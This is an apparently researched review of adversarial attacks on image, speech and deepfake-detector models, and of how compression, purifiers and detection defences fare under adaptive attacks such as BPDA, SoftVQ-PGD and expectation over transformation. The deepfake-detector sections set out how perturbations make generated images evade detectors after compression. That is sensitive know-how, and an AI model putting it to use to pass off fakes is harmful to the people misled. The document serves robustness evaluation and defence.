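*Keep It Real*, which the same group published that August, is a stricter test on all ImageNet classes, with more compressors and more kinds of adaptive attack. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. CRDR is a learned compressor with an adjustable setting for realism, and Hyperprior is an older one trained only to keep reconstructions close to the originals.

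| Compressor | No attack | Attack ignores compressor | Gradients through compressor | BPDA with identity | BPDA with trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
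| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

For JPEG, the attack using the imitation lowered accuracy slightly more than the attack using gradients through smooth JPEG. This doesn't show that the imitation's gradients were better, because its attack took 100 steps and the smooth JPEG attack took only ten. With 400 steps on 5,000 images, the smooth JPEG attack lowered accuracy to 0.26%, compared with 5.19% for the imitation.

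Hyperprior's accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 attack steps with its own gradients, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the result. The paper then replaced those gradients with random numbers and got 79.22%, which means the gradients contained almost no useful information. This is gradient masking. Another sign of it in the table is that the attack that ignored Hyperprior did far more damage than the attack that used its gradients. The "white-box" attack alone would have made Hyperprior look like a nearly perfect defence, although the imitation reduced its accuracy to 0.98%.

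No single method was strongest on every compressor. The imitation worked best on Hyperprior, but gradients through the compressor worked better on HiFiC and both versions of CRDR, even with a tenth of the steps. *Keep It Real* reports the most damaging attack for each compressor, so accuracy may be lower still if the most damaging attack is chosen for each image.

Adapting an attack to compression does not always restore its full strength. In the August 2026 robot test in *DRIFT*, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time without compression and 2% of the time with JPEG at quality 50. Including that compression in the search for the attack raised its success to 28.7%.

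### Compressing the picture many times

Räber and colleagues also found that repeated compression seemed to be a strong defence. On Imagenette, five rounds of JPEG kept the ResNet-50's accuracy above 90% at 8/255, even though the attack used gradients through all five rounds. Even 50 rounds barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

The August paper showed that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. It varied the number of rounds in the attack and in the defence separately, again with a budget of 8/255.

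| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 69.92 | 67.92 |
| 50 | 10 | 69.92 | 58.76 |
| 50 | 1 | 69.92 | 7.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 71.54 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 25 | 80.64 | 78.94 |

An attacker who pretended that the defence had only one round reduced accuracy to 7.10%, almost as low as for a defence that really had one. In the control in the last row, an attack using gradients computed through 25 rounds of JPEG barely reduced the accuracy of a model with no defence, so those gradients were useless whatever the defence was.

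Shin and Song's formula suggests why. Suppose a coefficient, divided by its step, is 0.4 away from a whole number. Smooth rounding has a slope of 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 there, and leaves the coefficient 0.4³ = 0.064 from the whole number. In the second round, the slope is 3 × 0.064², or about 0.012. In the third it is about 0.0000002, and the product of the three slopes is roughly a billionth. PGD uses only the sign of a slope, not its size, but with numbers this small, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can easily determine the sign.

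The real defence gains little from the extra rounds, because a picture stops changing after a few compressions at the same quality. One round is therefore a good substitute for 50 when computing gradients. This is BPDA with a simpler compressor in place of the imitation.

### Do realistic reconstructions resist attack?

High-realism CRDR was the most robust compressor in the table above, and *Keep It Real* argues that realism is the reason. Here, reconstructions are realistic if, as a group, they are statistically hard to distinguish from natural photographs. An individual reconstruction may still differ from its original because some of its texture is invented.

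The paper suggests that this helps in two ways. Realistic pictures resemble the ones the classifier trained on, so it handles them better than blurred or blocky ones. The invented details may also cover up the attacker's changes. This develops Dziugaite and colleagues' idea of moving an attacked picture back among natural photographs, but uses a trained network instead of JPEG, which did this badly.

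CRDR allows a fairly clean test because the same network can run at low or high realism. The table shows its accuracy at 4/255 as the attack, which uses gradients through the compressor, takes more steps.

| Steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

Testing with only ten attack steps overstated the high-realism version's accuracy by at least 17 points. However, high realism was still well ahead after 400 steps, when accuracy in both columns had nearly stopped falling. Part of its lead comes from higher accuracy on clean pictures, which was 62.02% at high realism and 46.14% at low. The attack left 31% of the clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low, so after adjusting for this difference, realism still helps, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5.

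The paper gives several reasons for thinking that this isn't gradient masking. One is that high-realism CRDR fails at larger budgets, with accuracy falling to 1.30% at 16/255 after 400 steps. This shows that its gradients contain some useful information, unlike Hyperprior's. It doesn't show that the search at 4/255 came close to finding every adversarial example, because a partly masked model can also fail once the budget is large enough.

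Another reason is the shape of the loss. The paper measured how much the loss varied across a small region around attacked pictures, since PGD has trouble following a very jagged surface. The standard deviation was 0.316 with high realism and 0.334 with low realism, so realism doesn't seem to make the surface more jagged. But the standard deviation was only 0.054 for the classifier without a compressor, so both versions of CRDR make the surface about six times as uneven, and some masking may be present in both.

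Attacks that borrowed gradients from a different realism setting also suggest that CRDR masks its gradients. At 8/255, high-realism CRDR kept 23.92% accuracy against attacks using its own gradients and 21.18% against attacks using gradients from a less realistic setting, so its own gradients were not the best available. The paper also found that when CRDR compressed a picture several times, attacks that used fewer rounds of compression did better. It concludes that ordinary PGD does not fully overcome CRDR's masking.

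CRDR's true robust accuracy at 4/255 could be much lower than 19.22%, because stronger attacks are possible. The attacks with borrowed gradients ran for only ten steps, and running them for 400 would be an obvious next test. All the attacks on the classifier maximised cross-entropy and relied on gradients of some kind. The study didn't repeat its runs with different random seeds. It also left out compressors based on diffusion, the most realistic kind, because attacking them would have taken too much computation.

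The evidence for realism is also weaker when comparing different compressors. *Keep It Real* says that JPEG and ELIC consistently do worse than the high-realism compressors. This is true of JPEG, but ELIC's lowest accuracy in the table is 16.43%, higher than the 11.83% for HiFiC, a high-realism compressor. On the vision transformer, ELIC also beats HiFiC at 4/255 and trails it only narrowly at 8/255. Other differences between compressors evidently matter too, such as how much detail they discard.

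Even if the robustness is real, high-realism CRDR lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures from about 81% to 62%. Models trained to resist attacks do much better. Under PGD at 4/255, the 11 RobustBench models had between 58.0% and 70.7% accuracy without compression. Adding CRDR lowered this by 3.9 to 6.0 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean pictures, so there is no reason to put CRDR in front of one of these models.

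### Speech codecs and soft quantisation

Neural audio codecs have the same gradient problem as JPEG. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, r₁. The codec then finds the closest entry, q₁, in a learned table called a codebook, and passes the remainder, r₂ = r₁ − q₁, to a second codebook. Each further codebook stores part of what is left, so more codebooks give better sound but a larger file. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the closest entry the same, so the gradient is zero, as it is for rounding.

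Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs in front of two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. As a control, they first measured the effect of random noise. Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean recordings and 5.21% with random noise of up to 0.001, on a scale where the loudest point of each recording is 1. PGD with the same limit raised it to 38.46%. At a limit of 0.005, the rates were 5.51% with noise and 76.78% with PGD, so the attacks' effect came almost entirely from the choice of changes rather than their size.

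The next table gives Whisper's word error rate, in per cent, on audio that has first passed through a codec. Higher figures mean a more successful attack. The first column of results is for PGD computed without the codec. The others are for BPDA with the identity, averaged over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording. The neural codecs and Opus ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second, and MP3 at 8.

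| Codec | PGD, budget 0.001 | BPDA, budget 0.005 | BPDA, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 | 107.46 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 | 55.08 |
| EnCodec | 10.53 | 7.10 | 24.66 |
| DAC | 11.07 | 7.03 | 16.09 |
| Mimi | 8.94 | 7.04 | 23.15 |

BPDA seems to have been a poor attack on the neural codecs, which may explain why they look so robust. It took the codec into account and had five times the budget, yet it caused fewer errors than PGD that ignored the codec, which should never happen with a good adaptive attack. (BPDA ran on 500 of the 1,000 recordings used for PGD, but the gap for DAC is probably too large for that to explain it.) Prescott and colleagues also found that BPDA raised the loss only modestly during the attacks.

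The identity function is a bad substitute here because it is accurate only when a codec's output is close to its input. At these low bitrates, a neural codec rebuilds the sound from a small number of codebook entries, and the result can sound right without closely matching the original waveform. The identity function also gives no information about which entry the codec will choose.

Prescott and colleagues therefore designed an attack, SoftVQ-PGD, that replaces the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them. Entry j's weight is proportional to exp(−dⱼ/τ), where dⱼ is its squared distance from the list of numbers being stored and τ is a temperature. If there are two entries, with squared distances of 1 and 2, their weights at τ = 1 are 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in the sound shifts this balance, which gives the attack a usable slope. At τ = 0.1, the closer entry has a weight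 of more than 0.9999, so the average is almost the same as the real codec's choice. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 over its 100 steps, and the final test always uses the real codec.

At a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally caused more errors than the other two attacks, especially on codecs with a small or moderate number of codebooks. When PGD ignored the codec, a moderate number of codebooks often gave the lowest error rate, because fewer codebooks damaged the speech and more codebooks preserved the attack. Under SoftVQ-PGD, the error rate mostly fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks increased, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. A developer who used ordinary PGD to choose the number of codebooks would therefore have picked a setting with little or no advantage against an attacker who knew about the codec.

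Under PGD at 0.001, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 10.06% with no codec. The older codecs raised it to 16.66% (Opus) and 17.51% (MP3), while the neural codecs lowered it to between 5.17% and 6.28%.

SoftVQ-PGD is probably not the strongest attack either. It used the same temperatures for every codec, although the distances between codebook entries differ in scale. If the two squared distances in the example were 0.01 and 0.02, the weights at τ = 0.1 would be 0.52 and 0.48. The attack would then optimise against a blend of two entries when the real codec uses only one. Prescott and colleagues chose not to tune the temperatures for each codec and say that their results are not worst-case estimates. Their attack also uses the soft codec in both the forward and backward passes, so using the real codec in the forward pass, as BPDA does, might make it stronger.

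## How do detectors of AI-generated images and video fare under attack and compression?

People who pass off generated pictures as photographs have a reason to fool detectors, and websites usually compress uploaded pictures. Detectors of AI-generated media therefore often face an attack followed by compression, f(C(x+δ)). They are also harder to protect than ordinary classifiers because they rely on faint traces that are easy to disturb and that fade as generators improve.

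In most of the tests so far, compression weakened the attacks without restoring the detector's original accuracy.

### Compressed video in 2020

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) tested attacks and compression together in an early paper, *Adversarial Deepfakes*. They attacked fake videos made by four face-manipulation programs, then saved them as uncompressed frames, as MJPEG (which compresses each frame separately as a JPEG) and as H.264 (a common format that also exploits similarities between frames). The table shows the percentage of fake frames that the detector XceptionNet classified as real. The average change is the largest change to any pixel value in each frame, averaged over frames, on a scale of 0 to 255.

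| Attack | Average change | Uncompressed | MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 99.85 | 58.46 |
| Plain, with larger changes | 2.0 | 99.85 | 74.69 |
| Averaged over transformations | 2.0 | 99.91 | 84.96 |
| Averaged over transformations, with larger changes | 3.3 | 99.91 | 98.23 |

The attacks in the last two rows use expectation over transformation, with random blurring, noise, shifts and resizing. The changes survived compression even though it was not among these transformations. Comparing 58.46% with 98.23% exaggerates the benefit of averaging over transformations, because the second attack also made changes about three times as large. With changes of equal size, averaging added about ten points.

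Hussain and colleagues tested H.264 compression only with the attack that averaged over transformations. Even under very heavy compression, XceptionNet classified 80.39% of the attacked fake frames as real. They don't report how many unattacked fakes it would have missed after the same compression, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

They also attacked a detector that examines seven frames at a time. An attacker who could only submit videos and read the scores succeeded on 87.99% of uncompressed sequences but only 24.43% after MJPEG compression. Averaging over transformations raised the success rate after compression to 51.02%. Without any attack, the detector misclassified about 8% of the fakes.

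### Pictures after social-media processing

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, include the baseline that the video study lacks. They tested four image detectors with and without attacks, at three levels of processing. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. Heavy processing blurs the image, halves its size, applies JPEG compression at quality 20 and adds noise.

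In most of the attacks, the attacker had no access to the detector under test and used the other three instead. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The attacker altered real photographs to look fake and fakes to look real. The table gives the average AUC of the four detectors on real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.708 |
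| PGD on one other detector | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| PGD on the other three together | 0.234 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| The same, with random resizing during the attack | 0.041 | 0.113 | 0.478 |
| One fixed change added to every picture | 0.469 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Repeated queries to the detector under test | 0.797 | 0.749 | 0.594 |

Under the strongest attack, the detectors had an AUC of 0.041, meaning that they ranked nearly every fake as more real than the photographs. Heavy processing stopped the attack from reversing the ranking, but it raised the AUC only to 0.478, so the detectors were about as useful as guessing.

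The averages also don't show that heavy processing alone ruined one detector, DRCT-ConvB. Its AUC was 0.403 after heavy processing and 0.430 when the strongest attack came first, so the attack did no further damage. For UnivFD, the corresponding AUCs were 0.881 and 0.517, and the attack caused most of the loss. Mavali and colleagues describe processing alone as having only a slight effect on the detectors, which fits UnivFD but not DRCT-ConvB.

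Light compression can help a little. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that, like the one Zhou and Wang tested, classify a picture by how much it changes when a generator's encoder and decoder rebuild it. The attacks altered fakes so that they changed more when rebuilt, as photographs do. Pixel changes of at most three or four levels out of 255 were generally enough to bring the AUC down to 0.5 or below.

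JPEG compression at quality 90 then raised the detectors' scores slightly, probably by disrupting the attacker's changes. Stronger compression lowered them again because it damaged the evidence the detectors rely on more than it damaged the attack. The study used 300 fakes and only 100 photographs, so the small gain at quality 90 is less certain than the large losses under attack.

### Stored attacks as a screening test

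Building attacks takes skill and computing time, so some researchers publish collections of attacked pictures that anyone can run through a detector. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is the largest example here. It contains attacked versions of 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 pictures from four generators, each attacked at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. The main set, made with PGD, has 72,000 attacked pictures. The current release adds two sets of the same size, one made with Auto-PGD and one with an attack designed to transfer between models, for a total of 216,000.

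The PGD attack averages the loss over seven detectors at once:

(1/7) · [L(f₁(x+δ), y) + … + L(f₇(x+δ), y)].

A change that raises this average has to work on several detectors, so it is more likely to work on others. Eddoubi and colleagues used only ten steps because a longer search can fit the changes too closely to the seven detectors. In their trials, tripling the number of steps changed the result by at most 4.6 points. They saved the images as PNG files, so no lossy compression followed the attack.

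The attack success rate is the fall in AUC divided by the clean AUC. If a detector's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the success rate is 50%, although the detector is now slightly worse than random guessing. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that half the fakes escaped detection.

To imitate a detector that the attacker has never seen, they left out each of the seven in turn and attacked the other six. At 16/255, the success rates ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. The finished set was less effective against most of the nine detectors that weren't used to make it. Success rates on seven of them were between 12.6% and 27.7%, but OmniAID's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34.

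Some of those lower figures may not show any weakness to attacks. In an earlier control on the original seven detectors, random noise within the same budgets had average success rates of 9.8% to 15.9%. Three of the nine new detectors had attack success rates within that range, at 12.6% to 14.7% for a budget of 16/255.

According to Eddoubi and colleagues, a detector that does badly on RAID isn't robust, but one that does well may still fail against an attack designed for it. In their experiments with a perturbation budget of 16/255, a detector by Corvi and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 on images altered to fool a different, CLIP-based detector, but 0.00 on images altered to fool Corvi's detector itself.

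A stored set of attacked images also can't test a new defence against an attacker who studies it and searches again, because the images are already fixed. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, by Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem. They ran seven recent detectors on a set of fakes that Abdullah and colleagues had published in 2024, and accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%. Those fakes contain no added noise, because the attack alters the image generator instead of the finished picture. They then added new statistical features to the best detector, which raised its accuracy on the set from 81.9% to 97.15%, but the fakes had not been adapted to those features.

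Every fake in that set predates the defence. Shahjahan and colleagues warn that an attacker could adapt to a detector trained on attacked images, but an attacker could adapt to their defence too.

The testing of Mavali and colleagues' defence has a similar gap. They replaced the CLIP network inside UnivFD with a version trained to resist attacks. AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.844 on clean images but rose from 0.000 to 0.757 under their strongest attack. They apparently still created that attack using the other original detectors, one of which uses the same CLIP network as the original UnivFD. The replacement may have helped partly by making UnivFD less like the models used to create the attack. Measuring how much of the gain came from this would require attacking the defended detector itself.

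### Training on attacks when the data or model changes

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested whether adversarial training still helps when attacker and defender differ. Their benchmark is named for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. It covers five detectors of manipulated faces and three attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also targets frequency patterns. The detectors were trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested on both that dataset and Celeb-DF. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over detectors and attacks.

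| Training | Same dataset, same model | Same dataset, another model | Celeb-DF, same model | Celeb-DF, another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, built on all five models | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Adversarial training helped greatly on the original dataset, but most versions of it made the detectors slightly worse on attacked Celeb-DF images. For clean images, the AUC barely changed on FaceForensics++ and rose by two or three points on Celeb-DF.

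The paper reports that PGD training improved the same model's result on Celeb-DF by 10.3%, but the table shows the average error over all three attacks rising from 53.0% to 58.4%, a relative increase of about 10%. The paper calculated the improvement by comparing the 58.4% average with 65.1%, the starting error for the PGD attack alone.

Adversarial training protected the detectors mainly against the attacks used in training. After PGD training, the error rate on PGD images from the same model fell from 99.6% to about 0.1%, but it was still about 30% for each of the other two attacks. Detectors trained on two of the attacks misclassified 30% to 36% of images from the third.

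Serrano and colleagues built all the test attacks on the original detectors and then tested the retrained detectors on the stored images. Even the 1.1% therefore isn't a white-box result, although they treat it as one. An attacker with access to a retrained detector would use that detector's gradients.

Their PGD also takes only four steps, with a budget of 9/255. They chose the number of steps by checking when the changes reached the edge of the budget, but an attack can reach the edge without finding the most damaging point on it. Four steps were plenty against the undefended detectors on FaceForensics++, but too few to establish how robust the retrained ones are. That would require running more steps directly against each retrained detector, rather than against the original ones.

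The Celeb-DF columns need caution for two more reasons. The success rate includes images that the detector would have misclassified without an attack, so guessing alone would give a rate of 50% when real and fake images are equally common. As the paper describes the experiment, the attacker's models were also trained on FaceForensics++, so these columns change the test images but not the attacker's training data. In the "same model" column, the attacker of an undefended detector would then have its exact gradients, which makes PGD's success rate of only 65.1% puzzling. The attack may have been too weak on these images.

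The benchmark doesn't vary compression, which Serrano and colleagues leave to future work.

### Detecting the attack itself

A website could also look for signs that somebody has attacked a picture, whether the picture is real or generated. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried several ways to do this. Their most successful method smooths the picture with a small median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It then measures how far a detector's score moves:

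|f(T(x)) − f(x)|,

where T is the filter and f is the score before its conversion to a probability. An attacker's finely tuned changes should stop working after smoothing, so the score should move further for an attacked picture than for an untouched one.

With the detector EFFORT and no compression, this measure separated attacked from unattacked pictures with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the source of the pictures. Compression weakened it quickly. On face swaps, the AUC was:

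| JPEG quality | AUC |
|---|---|
| No compression | 0.89 |
| 95 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.69 |
| 70 | 0.47 |

The measure went from weak at JPEG quality 80 to useless at 70. That is a sharp fall for a small change in compression, since libjpeg's rounding steps are only about 1.5 times as large at 70 as at 80. Kim and colleagues found no combination of filters that worked at 70 or below, and they suggest that compression had erased the fine changes the filter responds to. Attacks can still work at such low qualities, though. Mavali and colleagues' strongest attack left an AUC of 0.113 after resizing and JPEG compression at quality 50.

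Compression can also cause false alarms. An earlier method compared how eight detectors responded to cropping and reached an AUC of 0.981 in a pilot. On the competition's test images, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of those with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90, but 87.2% of those below 50, because JPEG compression had changed the detectors' responses in much the same way as an attack.

Another method used distances to measure how unusual a picture's internal features were. It separated the groups perfectly in a pilot with 100 pictures of each kind. On the full test set, however, it recognised none of the team's own 1,002 attacked pictures. The full set was more varied, which changed the scale of the distances, so the pilot's decision rule no longer worked.

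### Why results differ between studies

In the image studies, compression weakens attacks on detectors that use CLIP more than attacks on convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. In RAID's experiments at 16/255, JPEG at quality 75 reduced the attack's success on CLIP detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%, but made little difference on convolutional networks. Mavali and colleagues found a similar pattern with PGD on three detectors. Medium processing raised the AUCs of the two CLIP detectors from almost zero to 0.456 and 0.505, while the AUC of DRCT-ConvB, a convolutional network, rose only from 0.081 to 0.268.

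The protection also depends on the attack. When Mavali and colleagues added random resizing to the attack, the two CLIP detectors scored only 0.064 and 0.076 after the same processing. RAID's post-JPEG figures are relative to the AUC without compression or attack, so they include any damage from JPEG itself.

What the attacker knows can matter more than which detector is attacked. RAID and a study by Mavali and colleagues both tested the detector by Corvi and colleagues against PGD attacks at 8/255 built on several other detectors. Its AUC was 0.846 in Mavali and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion images and 0.26 in RAID's. The most likely reason is that RAID's attacker also had a detector with nearly the same architecture, while Mavali and colleagues' attacker had none that similar. In RAID, images built on that detector alone reduced the AUC to 0.09. The two studies also trained the Corvi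 detector on different data, which may account for some of the difference.

The usual distinction between white-box and black-box attackers is less useful for reconstruction-based detectors, because someone who makes a fake with an open-source generator already has the encoder and decoder that the detector relies on. Demchenko and colleagues found that the attack also worked when the detector used a different generator's encoder and decoder.

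A detector's score can depend on the choice of test images, even without an attack. HIVE, a commercial detector, detected 96% of unattacked fakes in Mavali and colleagues' test but only 60% in RAID's. After the attacks, it detected 84% and 44%. The attacks lowered the scores by similar amounts, 12 and 16 points, so most of the gap between the final scores existed before the attacks. RAID's images were small crops, compressed to match the real photographs, which may have made the fakes harder to detect. HIVE's software may also have changed between the tests, and RAID's figures come from only 50 fakes.

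A single score can also combine attacks with different purposes. In Mavali and colleagues' test, HIVE's accuracy on real photographs fell from 99% to 52%, a much larger drop than on fakes. This drop matters if someone wants to discredit a genuine photograph, but someone trying to pass off a fake has no reason to alter real ones. Demchenko and colleagues attacked only fakes, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable with those from RAID or from Mavali and colleagues.

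Poorly set thresholds explain some apparent failures. In Shahjahan and colleagues' test, the detector ManifoldBias had an accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than guessing. Its average precision, which summarises how well it ranks fakes above real pictures across all thresholds, was 0.706. It could still partly separate the two classes, but its threshold was wrong for these pictures.

Kim and colleagues also made a threshold mistake in the competition's detection task, by judging an extra rule on counts instead of rates. The rule would label more pictures as fake. In a test on 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real pictures, it caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real pictures, an apparent gain of 433. But those were 16.5% of the fakes and 19.6% of the real pictures, so with equal numbers of each, the rule would have added more errors than it removed. With the rule in place, their system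 correctly identified 99.4% of the organisers' fakes but only 43% and 57% of the pictures in two sets of real ones.

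## Which mistakes have made defences look stronger than they were?

Attempts to detect attacked pictures have a long record of failure. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six of the ten did much worse than their papers had reported, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them.

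Some defences looked strong because they were tested against weak attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the images made by FGSM and another simple attack. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change producing a chosen wrong label. The best version of the detector they could train caught only 81% of these images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones, even though the attack did not try to evade it. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded with changes too small to see.

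Testing detectors on the same attack they were trained on also made them look stronger than they were. Two such detectors caught about 98% of attacked handwritten digits. An attack designed to fool both the detector and the classifier succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always exactly zero. Attacks usually changed those pixels, so attacked digits stood out. On CIFAR-10, the detector found no difference between attacked and ordinary images.

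The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation to the quantity the attack minimised, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A tester who stopped there might have reported a useful defence. The attack had failed because the variation and the classifier's scores were on such different scales that it couldn't balance them. Carlini and Wagner then required the attack to make several fixed versions of the randomised network give the wrong label, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though still invisible, so the detector did make attacks harder.

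### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attackers, but seven relied on gradients that misled the attack. The re-test broke six of those seven completely and one partially. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of them at a budget of 0.031.

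| Defence | Original claim | What the original attack lacked | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | Useful gradients through the encoding | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | New random choices at each step | 0 |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | 46 | Any gradients through the purifier | 9 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a small change has no effect unless it crosses a level. The defence's designers built a special attack for this encoding and trained the model on it. Their own results suggested that the attack was weak, because adversarial images made using a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. A corrected attack lowered accuracy to 30%,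 well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the model had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained on.

The resizing defence chooses among about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of these and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible", but expectation over transformation doesn't need to try every combination.

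The two defences that held up both used training on attacked images, and their papers had claimed only modest robustness. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15% against perturbations limited to about half the size.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Almost no defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose. Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

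One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes gradients useless. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at one point doesn't predict its value nearby. With adversarial training, the defence had 50.0% accuracy under attack in its designers' tests. Tramèr and colleagues first raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 400, but the attack still found adversarial examples mostly by luck. They then estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had destroyed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally provides.

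In another case, the attack had the wrong objective. The defence was a detector that adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. It can detect PGD because PGD pushes the wrong label's score abnormally high. It can also detect attacks that minimise the change to the picture, because they stop right beside a decision boundary, where noise easily flips the classifier's answer. The detector's designers had tried averaging PGD over the noise, but that did not correct the abnormal scores, and they reported catching 71.4% of attacks.

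Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture of another class, x_t, and altered the attacked picture x′ to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the classifier's list of scores. The attacked picture then had the scores of an ordinary picture, and the detector caught at most 17%. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, it caught none.

### A new defence that AutoAttack didn't break

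Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", looked more convincing than most. It gives the classifier noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. It did well under AutoAttack without any adversarial training. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", cat-like features appeared in the image, as they often do with robust models.

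In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) strengthened the attack one step at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255, and each attack listed after "PGD, 500 steps" adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
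| Plain average of the layers during the search | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The defence's rule for combining the layers masked the gradients, so the attack used a plain average of the layers during its search. The tester then ran the finished images through the real defence. These results come from only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error. They apply to the released version of the defence, because the larger models, which had slightly higher reported scores, were not public.

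Testing the attack itself would have exposed the problem earlier. To do this, the tester retrains the model's last layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then counts how many the attack finds. A sound attack should find them all, but the attack in the original evaluation found only 60%.

Re-tests can be wrong too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test ran its attack in several stages and restarted the budget for changes to each image at every stage, which allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found the error. The team now saves the attacked images and uses a separate program to test them against the original data and defence.

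### Wrong gradients in tests of diffusion purifiers

Robustness estimates for diffusion-based purifiers have fallen several times as testing improved. The first tests of DiffPure, one of the best known, only approximated its gradients, because computing them exactly took too much memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and found that DiffPure and a similar purifier, GDMP, were weaker than claimed. *ADBM* (2024) reviewed three successive ways of attacking DiffPure and judged them all insufficient. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then reported faults in every earlier program for computing exact gradients.

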